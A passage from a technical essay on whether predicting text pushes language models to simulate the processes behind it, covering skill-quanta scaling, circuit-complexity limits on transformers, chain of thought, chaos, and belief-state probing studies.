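L_n ≈ L_∞ + C · n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss with every quantum learned and C is another constant. The loss therefore falls smoothly as n grows, in the pattern that researchers see when they train larger and larger models, even though each skill arrives suddenly.

To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input specifies a subtask and contains 100 bits. Each subtask has its own set of three bits, and the network has to predict whether they contain an odd number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on a subtask typically stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly.

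The evidence from language is weaker. In models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. This could mean that several quanta contribute to each token, or that there are no quanta. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 predictions by which weights they depended on, and compared the group sizes with the frequencies their theory implies. The sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24 instead of the expected 1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

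If the theory is roughly right, the network could fail to learn the orbit skill because it sees too few examples or trains for too few steps. The theory assumes that each skill needs some minimum number of examples, but the ten million in the calculation above seem plenty. It also suggests that the number of training steps a skill takes is inversely proportional to its frequency. Suppose a skill that helps on one token in a hundred takes 1,000 steps. The orbit skill is 10,000 times rarer, so it would take 10 million. Ten trillion tokens in batches of four million make only 2.5 million steps, so training would end long before the network learned to simulate the orbit, even though the simulation would have been worth learning.

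*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) disputes the timing, pointing out that the inverse relation only makes sense for plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its slope. Language models usually train with methods such as Adam, which take larger steps for weights whose slopes have been small. In the paper's Domino model, the network learns skills one after another, and the time to learn *n* of them is proportional to *n*. The time to learn a skill then depends on its rank, which grows more slowly than its rarity. For exponents between 1.4 (the value in the 500-subtask experiment) and 1.08, the orbit skill would take between 700 and 5,000 times as long as the common one. The training run is long enough to learn it at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

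Both estimates assume the network must learn the whole orbit skill from almanacs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantum theory for leaving out how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys more recent work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. An orbit simulation needs multiplication, coordinates and a formula for acceleration, each of which also helps predict much other text. The network may only have to learn from the almanacs how to combine them. This seems to me the best reason to think a general text model could learn a simulation even if text on that subject would reward it only slightly.

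### What a limited learner reaches

The argument that predicting text rewards simulating its causes applies to the best possible predictor, and no real network is close to that. One reply to Yudkowsky uses the example of a rock paper scissors game in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the code. A trained player that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about codes, and we can't infer what that player does from the difficulty of perfect play.

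Finzi and colleagues found much the same with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and its two neighbours'. They gave language models a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. An exact simulator takes only a few lines of code and would bring the loss to zero. But the models made no progress on rule 30, an automaton that produces chaotic patterns. With limited computation, they could predict its output no better than random noise.

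On Rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly. A further experiment compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that generated the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better, probably because they had learned how recurring shapes move and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the models that generated intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. A limited learner may therefore learn a coarse model of the system instead of an exact simulation, and the number of steps a network can carry out affects which one it learns.

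Limited networks do sometimes learn to infer hidden causes. In another test, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table giving the probability of each symbol after each other symbol, and gave the model part of the table. The model learned to use the part it was given and estimate the rest from the sequence, and its loss matched the theoretical optimum. The program that generated the data never had to estimate anything, so this confirms Yudkowsky's point that prediction can require more than generation. When they hid cells from the starting row of a rule 30 automaton and ran it for only four steps, models again reached the best possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Training can find such inferences when they take little computation, but the incentive to predict well does not by itself reduce the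 computation they require.

### What people write and what is true

Almanacs from before Kepler often put Mars in the wrong place, and a model trained to predict them gets a lower loss by giving the printed position than the true one. The immediate cause of the printed position is the astronomer's calculation, which used an outdated model based on circles, so training rewards simulating that calculation rather than the planet's motion. Similarly, a model trained on human chess games learns to predict the moves people play, which are often not the best ones.

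Nevertheless, the truth can help to predict what people write. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates how much it helps in a simple case. Suppose that a fraction ρ of texts come from sources that always give the right answer, and the rest come from sources that pick one of *A* possible answers at random. A model that knows the facts and can tell which kind of source it is reading has an average loss of (1 − ρ) ln A, because the random answers are the only ones it cannot predict. With ρ = 0.8 and 100 possible answers, this is 0.92 nats. A model that knows the facts but cannot tell the sources apart has a loss of at least 1.41 nats. Recognising the source therefore lowers the loss by at least 0.49 nats, but the model must also know the facts to benefit.

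Training a model on both old and modern almanacs rewards it for learning both methods of calculation and when to use each. The model may also learn from worked examples. If a textbook goes through an orbit line by line, each line requires only a small calculation, and the model can copy the author's method instead of discovering its own. It then makes little difference whether the model simulates the planet or a person calculating the planet's position, as long as the person's method is right.

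### Whether the text contains enough information

Texts leave out much of what determines them. janus concedes that the words a language model sees are usually far from enough to determine the process behind the next word. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) measures one form of this problem. The lowest possible loss is higher for a model that sees only the last *l* tokens than for one that sees all the preceding tokens, and the difference is exactly the information that the missing tokens would have added about the next one. For example, if a report mentions Mars but gave the date too many pages ago for the model to see, knowledge of gravity is not enough to work out the planet's position. A simulator could still try every plausible date and spread its probability over the results, but this would reduce the loss by less and take more computation than if the date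 were visible.

Sutskever replies that information missing from one text often appears in others. He told Huang that models trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue, without ever seeing a colour. Facts about the visual world enter text slowly, but a model that reads trillions of words can collect them. The example shows that text can convey more than one might expect, but colour similarity is a fixed relationship, and a simulation also needs a rule for how things change.

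For planets, at least, the written record contains enough data to work out the shape of their orbits. Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses by using Tycho Brahe's tables of observed positions, and a language model can be trained on far more accurate tables than Brahe's. But a program that computes ellipses predicts undisturbed orbits about as well as one that computes forces, so training on tables of those orbits rewards both programs about equally.

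## What a transformer can compute in one pass and over many tokens

Training can produce a simulation only if some setting of the network's weights carries it out. For a single planet orbiting a star, a small network has such a setting. The number of steps a network can simulate in one forward pass is harder to determine. It depends partly on the system, because in some systems a network can compute a later state without computing the states in between.

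### Universal approximation and lookup tables

The best-known capacity result is the universal approximation theorem of 1989. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the mathematical assurance that neural networks could represent any continuous function. More exactly, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any permitted error, however small, some network with a single feed-forward step stays within that error over the whole range. The rule that turns a planet's position into its acceleration is continuous as long as the planet stays away from the star, so the theorem covers it.

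But the theorem sets no useful limit on the size of the network, and even a network that acts as a lookup table satisfies it. In the orbit task, suppose the network predicts from the four latest tokens, each given as 7,000 numbers with a single 1 at the correct bin. A hidden unit can add up the four numbers for one combination of bins, subtract 3, and set negative results to zero. It then outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for every other, and the second matrix can attach any answer to it. With one unit per combination, the network can reproduce any rule, but it needs 7,000⁴ units. That is about 2.4 quadrillion, some 6,000 times the number of weights in Llama 3.1 405B. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out the same problem in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*. A large enough network can compute any function of *n* bits, but the naive construction grows exponentially with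 *n*.

The force program needs far fewer units. Hidden units that set negative numbers to zero can draw any curve as a chain of straight segments, and 100 segments approximate x² between −2 and 2 to within 0.0004. Squares also give products, since

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

One layer can therefore square the planet's coordinates, the next can turn x² + y² into 1/|**r**|³, and a third can multiply the result by x and by y to get the acceleration. This takes about 700 hidden units. If the planet stays between half and twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the error in its predicted next position is well under one bin width. Universal approximation holds for both this network and the table, so a claim about what a network can represent is informative only if it includes the network's size.

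### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Researchers compare transformers with circuits to find out what a network of limited size can do. A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length *n*.

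Two classes of problems matter most here, AC⁰ and TC⁰. Both are defined by circuits whose number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, but whose depth stays the same however long the input gets. AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. No AC⁰ circuit family can compute majority, so TC⁰ is strictly larger. Roughly, a very large team working in parallel could solve any problem in either class in a fixed number of rounds.

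William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer's forward pass stays inside TC⁰ if the number of layers is fixed and the network calculates with numbers whose length in bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n. The precision condition is fairly realistic, because 20 bits are enough to number a million tokens. The usual proof, which Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over up to n positions, which AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do at fixed depth.

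If the number of bits is also fixed, the transformer can no longer average accurately over long inputs, and its forward pass can compute only functions in AC⁰. Conversely, transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute everything in TC⁰ if their vectors can grow polynomially with input length. The TC⁰ limit is therefore about as tight as possible for networks of that width.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* also argues that other designs would probably have similar limits. Transformers are practical to train at huge scale because they process all positions in parallel, and a network designed to be that parallel has few sequential steps.

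### Written tokens as a machine's tape

Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next forward pass can build on it. How much this helps depends on the number of tokens. If the number grows only as the logarithm of the input length n, the model stays inside TC⁰. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), for logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of this for ordinary softmax attention with logarithmic precision.

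In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in one cell, writes a new symbol there, and moves left or right according to a finite table of rules. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so at each step it writes a token that records the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. It reconstructs the symbol now under the head from these records.

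Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes 1 and moves right. At cell 1 it writes 0 and moves right again, and at cell 2 it writes 1 and moves left. The transformer then takes three steps:

- It adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1.
- It looks for the latest earlier step at which the head was at cell 1, which is the second.
- It reads off the symbol written at that step, which is 0.

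Attention performs the lookup, but it averages values instead of summing them, so the first step gives ⅓ instead of 1. The construction corrects for this with layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size and so makes results from different numbers of steps comparable.

A Turing machine that runs for t steps needs about t tokens. Reproducing t tokens on a Turing machine may take about t² steps, because every new token attends to all the earlier ones. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, used these two conversions to prove that longer chains of thought keep adding power. If CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) tokens, then

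CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for every ε > 0 and every reasonable r(n) that is at least n. The symbol ⊊ means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. A long-established result, the time hierarchy theorem, shows that Turing machines can solve more problems if they get more time. Combining it with the two conversions only separates t tokens from t⁹. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by padding inputs with filler symbols, which turns a coarse separation into a fine one. There is therefore no general method for shortening long chains of thought by much. But the theorem does not identify which physical systems need long chains.

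### Fifty steps in one pass

A network can apply an update rule several times in one forward pass if each successive group of layers moves the planet forward by one record. With the three-layer construction above, a 100-layer model could compute 33 steps. If a wider network can do each step in two layers, it could compute 50, which is about 19 months of the Earth's orbit at roughly one record every twelve days. A network that works this way would therefore get only 5% of the way to a position 1,000 records ahead if it had to answer without generating intermediate steps. Adding filler to the prompt would not help, because every token position goes through the same 100 layers.

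The limit doesn't affect the training task, because the input includes the true latest positions and the network only has to move the planet forward once. It also disappears if the network writes out each position as it goes. Then 1,000 records take 2,000 tokens, and each forward pass again needs only one step. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a general theorem that, with chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally many layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window, the longest input that a model can take. A window of that size holds 128,000 records, or about 4,000 years of the Earth's orbit.

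Writing the state down loses precision, however. The network's activations can represent the planet's position precisely, but a token can only specify one of 7,000 bins, and rounding to the nearest bin can shift each coordinate by 0.007. Each component of a velocity calculated from two such positions can be wrong by 7% of the Earth's orbital speed. If the network used only its last two written positions, its predicted orbit would soon drift off course. It could avoid this by writing more digits for each number, which takes more tokens but no extra layers.

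### When a network can skip steps

Some systems have formulas that give a distant state directly. The easiest are linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix *A* times the present one. After 1,000 steps the state is A¹⁰⁰⁰ times the starting state, and A¹⁰⁰⁰ is also a matrix, which a single layer can store. If something also pushes the system at every step, the final state includes a weighted sum of the pushes, which attention is well suited to computing.

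An undisturbed planet is not a linear system, but it has a shortcut too. Kepler's equation relates time to the planet's place on its ellipse:

M = E − e · sin E

Here M is the time since the planet was closest to the star, expressed as an angle that grows by 2π per orbit. E is an angle that gives the planet's position on the ellipse, and e measures the ellipse's elongation, with 0 for a circle. No ordinary formula gives E, but Newton's method finds it quickly by repeatedly correcting a guess. For e = 0.2 and M = 1, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.1887 after one correction and 1.1853 after two, and the second result is accurate to about a millionth. A date a thousand orbits away takes no more corrections than one next week, because whole orbits can be subtracted from M.

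A fixed number of layers can therefore predict a single planet's position thousands of records ahead without computing the positions in between. For long forecasts in a single pass, a transformer's limited depth favours the ellipse program over the force program. The force program would have to compute every step, and could only reach the same point by writing tokens.

Shortcuts also exist for many finite automata. A light switch is an automaton with two states and inputs that either flip it or leave it alone. A step-by-step simulation updates the state after every input. The shortcut is to count the flips and check whether the total is odd, a problem known as parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. Changing any one of the n inputs changes the parity, but a one-layer transformer's output changes, on average, for only about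 √n of them. Earlier researchers had built two-layer transformers for parity using features that normal models lack, such as position codes that depend on the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that uses softmax attention and no such features.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a more general result, that transformers with few layers can simulate finite automata. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which shows that an automaton can be broken down into simpler components. A transformer can simulate each component without processing the inputs one by one, and the number of layers it needs depends on the components.

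Suppose a network has to track which cup is where as someone shuffles a row of cups. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting them is not enough. With four cups, the problem still breaks down into components that amount to counting, and a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of shuffles. The problem no longer breaks down this way when there are five cups. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) explains that composing a string of permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most researchers believe, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles.

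Even then, the number of layers doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of shuffles. The network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds. At two layers per round, this takes 20 layers, far fewer than a 100-layer model has.

Combining in pairs works because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, which is no harder to describe, and the same is true of matrices. For most nonlinear rules, nobody knows a short description of what a thousand steps do, and for some there is good reason to think that none exists. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110, a cellular automaton of the kind that Finzi and colleagues used, is P-complete. This means that the prediction problem is in P and that every other problem in P can be translated into it by a simple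 procedure. If a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision could predict Rule 110 from any starting row for any number of steps, every problem in P would be solvable with very little working memory, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. A transformer that writes out the successive rows avoids this obstacle.

P-completeness concerns the hardest cases, though. The rows that make Rule 110 hard to predict are carefully arranged to act as a computer, but a network might find shortcuts for the rows in its data.

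### Chaos and the digits it uses up

A system is chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. To keep the final error below δ, the simulation must start with about log₂(1/δ) + λt/ln 2 correct bits. The required precision therefore grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast goes.

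A standard example is the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so a starting value known to four decimal places is useless after about 13 steps, and a forecast 1,000 steps ahead requires about 300 decimal places. Yet this map also has a shortcut:

x_t = sin²(2^t · arcsin √x₀)

The formula avoids the intermediate steps, but it still needs all 300 digits of x₀, because multiplying by 2^t magnifies any error in them. Chaos is therefore a separate obstacle from the lack of a shortcut. More layers or more written tokens can make up for a missing shortcut, but they can't replace missing digits of x₀.

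A network that stores the logistic map's x in a single 20-bit number can follow the map for only about 20 steps. It can go further by spreading the digits of x over many activations or tokens. If it writes out every value, it needs 300 digits for the first and slightly fewer for each one after that, or about 150,000 digits for the whole forecast. The total grows as the square of the number of steps, which is polynomial. This assumes that the prompt contains all 300 digits of the starting value. For a real system, those digits have to come from measurements. No network, however large, can recover digits that nobody measured, so it can at best spread its probability over the states that are still possible.

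Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but only on very long timescales. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to only 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres in 100 million. Over the few thousand years that fit into a context window, rounding rather than chaos limits precision.

### Weights built by hand

The most direct way to prove that a transformer can compute something is to write down weights that do it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects methods for doing this, and several research groups have written compilers that translate code into weights. Google DeepMind's Tracr (2023) compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward steps. ALTA (2024) adds loops and compiles to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly.

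C-RASP, a related language, shows how such a translation works. Its central operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*). The compiler turns each count into an attention head with two of its matrices set to zero. All positions then get equal weight, so the head outputs the fraction that meet the condition. Comparing two such fractions can determine, for example, whether a string contains more ones than zeros. But C-RASP cannot direct attention according to content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that one retrieval task requires C-RASP programs of exponential size, although ordinary softmax attention solves it efficiently. So even if one of these languages cannot express a computation, a transformer may still be able to perform it.

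In 2023, Giannou and colleagues constructed the weights of a transformer that works as a general-purpose computer. It has 13 layers and runs in a loop, with each pass's output becoming the next pass's input. The input contains a program and its data, and the network executes the program's instructions as it loops. The researchers used it to run a calculator, a set of matrix operations and the training of a small neural network. It could also run an orbit program, and because the state stays in the activations between passes, it wouldn't have to be rounded to tokens. However, the weights only implement an interpreter and contain nothing about planets, so whoever writes the program has to supply the simulation. A network that simulates planets without such a program needs the force law, or Kepler's ellipses, in its weights.

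Training may not produce weights like these. According to Altabaa and colleagues, predictions that a task will be easy for transformers often rest on hand-built weights and are less reliable than predictions that a task will be hard.

### What "sufficiently large" means

People often summarise these results by saying that a sufficiently large transformer can simulate anything. What has to be large differs from one result to the next:

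| Result | What has to grow | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous function on a bounded range | Hidden units, as the permitted error shrinks | Layers |
| Everything in TC⁰ in one pass | Length of the vectors (polynomially) and bits per number (logarithmically), with the input | Layers |
| Five cups, by combining shuffles in pairs | Layers, with the logarithm of the number of shuffles | Size of each shuffle's description |
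| Everything in P | Written tokens (polynomially) and bits per number (logarithmically), with the input | Layers and weights |
| Any Turing machine | Written tokens, without limit, and bits per number with their logarithm | Layers and weights |
| A chaotic system | Known digits of the starting state, with the number of steps | Update rule |

Making a model's layers wider lets it store longer tables and approximate the force more accurately, but doesn't give it more sequential steps per pass. With the same weights, the model can take more steps in total by writing more tokens.

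The circuit limits also concern what happens as inputs get longer while the number of layers stays the same. They don't rule out any task at a fixed input length. For example, there are finitely many inputs of at most 256,000 tokens, so a large enough table could hold the right answer for each one. The limits still matter because that table would be too large for anyone to build.

### What remains unproved in December 2026

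Fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can provably solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. It is conjectured, but not proved, that tracking five cups and predicting Rule 110 lie outside TC⁰. Altabaa and colleagues, writing in October 2026, treat the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as unproved, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. If TC⁰ equaled P, a single pass through a wide enough transformer could solve every problem that a transformer can solve by writing polynomially many tokens.

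If a transformer's vectors stay the same length as the input grows, writing intermediate tokens provably lets it solve more problems. An ordinary computer can simulate one forward pass on n input tokens in roughly n² steps, and the time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems in P take longer than that. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve those problems too. The proof gives no reason to think that predicting how planets or proteins behave is one of them.

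The many AI-written proofs of 2026 haven't closed these gaps. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a complexity theory blog, still lists P versus NP as open in December. The blog also explains that the November proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, doesn't help much because it concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than circuits of logic gates. Progress on logic gates has been slow. In October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) put the best lower bounds for an explicit problem at between 3n and 4n gates, although almost all functions need exponentially many. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers have since noticed an argument for a better bound in a long OpenAI paper about matrix multiplication. If the argument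 is right, checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, but independent specialists haven't yet verified it. Separating P from TC⁰ would require proving that some problem in P can't be solved with polynomially many gates at any fixed depth.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, takes time exponential in n. This also refuted the hypothesis's strong form. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, gives the running time of the OpenAI algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), and The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis. The theorems on circuits and chain of thought in this section do not depend on it. However, Josh Alman and Zhao Song assumed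 the strong form in a 2023 proof that when the numbers in an attention step are large, no algorithm can compute its output, even approximately, in much less than quadratic time in the number of tokens. That proof no longer holds, but it concerned how fast a computer can run a transformer, so the limits on what a transformer can compute are unaffected.

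## What perfect prediction would require a model to represent

A network with room for a simulation may not need one to predict well. If training has reached the lowest possible loss, the model's probabilities equal the true ones in every context that occurs, so the model must respond differently to histories that lead to different futures. Whether its activations must also contain the state of the system that produced the data depends on how the network is built.

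### Next-token and whole-future equivalence

Two histories are next-token equivalent if the next token has the same probability distribution after both. They are whole-future equivalent if every continuation, of any length, has the same probability after both. Whole-future equivalent histories are always next-token equivalent, but the reverse is often false.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a study of small networks, provides an example. A walker starts at (0, 0) on a grid, makes 20 moves left, right, up or down, and must end at (0, 0). Obstacles block (1, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, 0), and all routes that obey these rules are equally likely. With four moves left, a walker at (0, 0) goes up or down with probability ½ each, because obstacles block the squares to its left and right. The same is true at (2, 0). If the walker goes up from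 (2, 0), its next move must be left, because the only route back to (0, 0) in three moves is left, left, down. If it goes up from (0, 0), five routes remain, and the next move is down with probability 0.4 and left, right or up with probability 0.2 each.

The log loss scores one token at a time, but it scores every token in the sequence, so a model that confuses the two places is penalized for predicting badly one move later. A model that predicts every token perfectly also gives the right probability to whole continuations, because these probabilities are products of single-token probabilities. For example, the probability of "up, left" is ½ × 1 = 0.5 from (2, 0) and ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 from (0, 0).

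A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and passes only a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. If two histories led to the same hidden state, the network would make the same predictions after both for as long as the same tokens followed. A recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must therefore have different hidden states for any two histories that are not whole-future equivalent. This argument does not apply to transformers, because they can reread earlier tokens.

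### Belief states

On the grid, the past moves determine the walker's position. In many other systems, the past leaves the state uncertain, and the most a predictor can have is a probability for each state the system might be in. Together, these probabilities form a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain the idea with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. It has three hidden states, one for each of the things it can be about to print. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of ⅓ for each state and revises these after every token by Bayes' rule:

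new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the probability of hidden state *i*, and *x* is the token that appeared. P(x, j | i) is the probability that the machine, when in state *i*, prints *x* and moves to state *j*, and P(x) is the probability of *x* under the old belief.

| Tokens seen | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random bit next) | Probability that the next token is 1 | If the next token is 0, probability that the one after it is 1 |
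|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 0 |

All three histories are next-token equivalent, but no two of them are whole-future equivalent.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from machines of this kind, then tested whether a linear decoder, usually called a linear probe, could recover the belief state. For one machine with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted. The probe recovered this fractal from the 64 activations of the last layer. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

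Another machine prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the belief states, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The network had therefore kept distinctions that predicting the next token did not require. The probe succeeded only when it combined activations from all the layers, because the last layer had already lost some of these distinctions.

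Perfect prediction does not require this kind of encoding. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly, even though a linear probe cannot recover its belief states. Their own experiments tested only whether belief states could be decoded, so they don't show whether the networks compute each belief from the previous one.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary language models, the largest with 9 billion weights. They prompted each model with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 machines, 30 of which they designed so that the training data were unlikely to contain them. The weights stayed fixed, so the models had to infer each machine from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending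 on the model and the machine. The researchers also altered the activations the probes identified. Targeted replacements left the predictions about as accurate as before, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

The models were not perfect predictors, though. For each family of machines, the 9-billion-weight model typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. A heuristic could reach that accuracy, so the evidence for belief states comes from the probes and interventions. In most cases, the intermediate layers contained enough information to predict better than the model did.

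### Two networks with the same loss

The networks in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* came much closer to perfect prediction. Besides the walker with obstacles, the paper uses one without obstacles and one that finishes at either (−4, 0) or (4, 0). For each walker, the number of moves so far and the current position are a sufficient statistic, which means that the rest of the past adds nothing to the prediction. After training on the first eight moves of such walks, the paper's 36 one- and two-layer transformers reached the lowest possible loss.

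They did so in two stages. The first attention step gives all the moves so far nearly equal weight and represents opposite moves by opposite vectors, so its average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. After right, right, up, for example, the average is (⅔, ⅓), and multiplying by three gives the position (2, 1). This step also produces a code for the number of moves. Later steps turn time and position into probabilities for the next move.

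Right after the attention step, a linear probe recovered these coordinates with an R² of 0.84 to 0.99 in all 36 transformers, on held-out combinations of time and position. After the feed-forward step, R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.86. Networks trained on different walkers had very similar activations after the attention step, and diverged only when they converted the shared map into probabilities for their own walker. The map also separated (0, 0) from (2, 0), although predicting the next move does not require that distinction.

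The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These reached the same loss, except for some of the smallest on the grid with obstacles. A probe could also read time and position from their hidden states, as the argument about recurrent networks implies. But time and position accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variation in those states, compared with 86% to 99% in the transformers after the attention step. The recurrent networks had no separate stage that contained little besides time and position. Reaching the lowest loss required them to have this information but not to arrange it in a particular way, so a network without a tidy internal map may still contain the same information.

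### Why a transformer can do without a running state

The grid transformers recalculate the position from all the earlier moves at every move, rather than updating it. Overwriting the position that a one-layer transformer has calculated after move 5 therefore changes its prediction of move 6 but not of move 7, because the next attention step reads the original moves. The network passes the intervention test for only one step, even though the decoded position is always right.

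*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general property of the design. Because attention can look up any past token, a transformer does not have to summarize the past in a compact state with a consistent update rule. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sequences, a perfect next-token predictor can pass less than a belief state to its output layer. On the grid, a perfect transformer could have the same final activations at (0, 0) and (2, 0), then distinguish the two positions one move later by rereading the earlier moves. A second theorem in the same paper shows that training a model to predict a fixed number of tokens ahead does not remove the problem.

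Teoh and colleagues propose an additional loss, in which a small second network receives the transformer's final activations and the actual next token, and predicts the transformer's final activations at the next position. They prove that if both the token predictions and the activation predictions are perfect, the final activations are a belief state. This is because the activations give the probabilities of the next token, and for each possible token, the second network gives the activations that would follow, which in turn give the probabilities of the token after that. Repeating these steps gives the probability of every continuation from the original activations.

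The extra loss seems to have a modest practical effect on language models. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained models on 10 million words with this loss. It improved accuracy on five of seven language-understanding tasks, but a change to the attention design mattered more for grammar.

### What each loss certifies

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, October 2026) distinguishes what a low next-token loss implies from what a low next-latent loss implies. Next-latent loss measures how well a model's next activations can be predicted. A next-latent loss of zero guarantees very little by itself. If a network produces the same activations for every input, they can be predicted perfectly any number of steps ahead, but the network can do no better with them than to assign each token its overall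 frequency.

A model can achieve a perfect next-token loss even if its activations can't run forward accurately on their own. In Hong's counterexample, the activations consist of a perfect predictive state and an extra component that drifts at random. The output layer ignores the extra component, so the token predictions are perfect. But if the activations evolve without new tokens, their expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps. This matters in practice because some recent language models take several steps in their activations before they write the next token.

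Hong's second network does not receive the next token, as the one in Teoh and colleagues' method does. Combining the two analyses gives:

| Loss at its minimum | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | The right probability for every token and continuation, in contexts that occur | That the final activations are a belief state, or can run forward alone |
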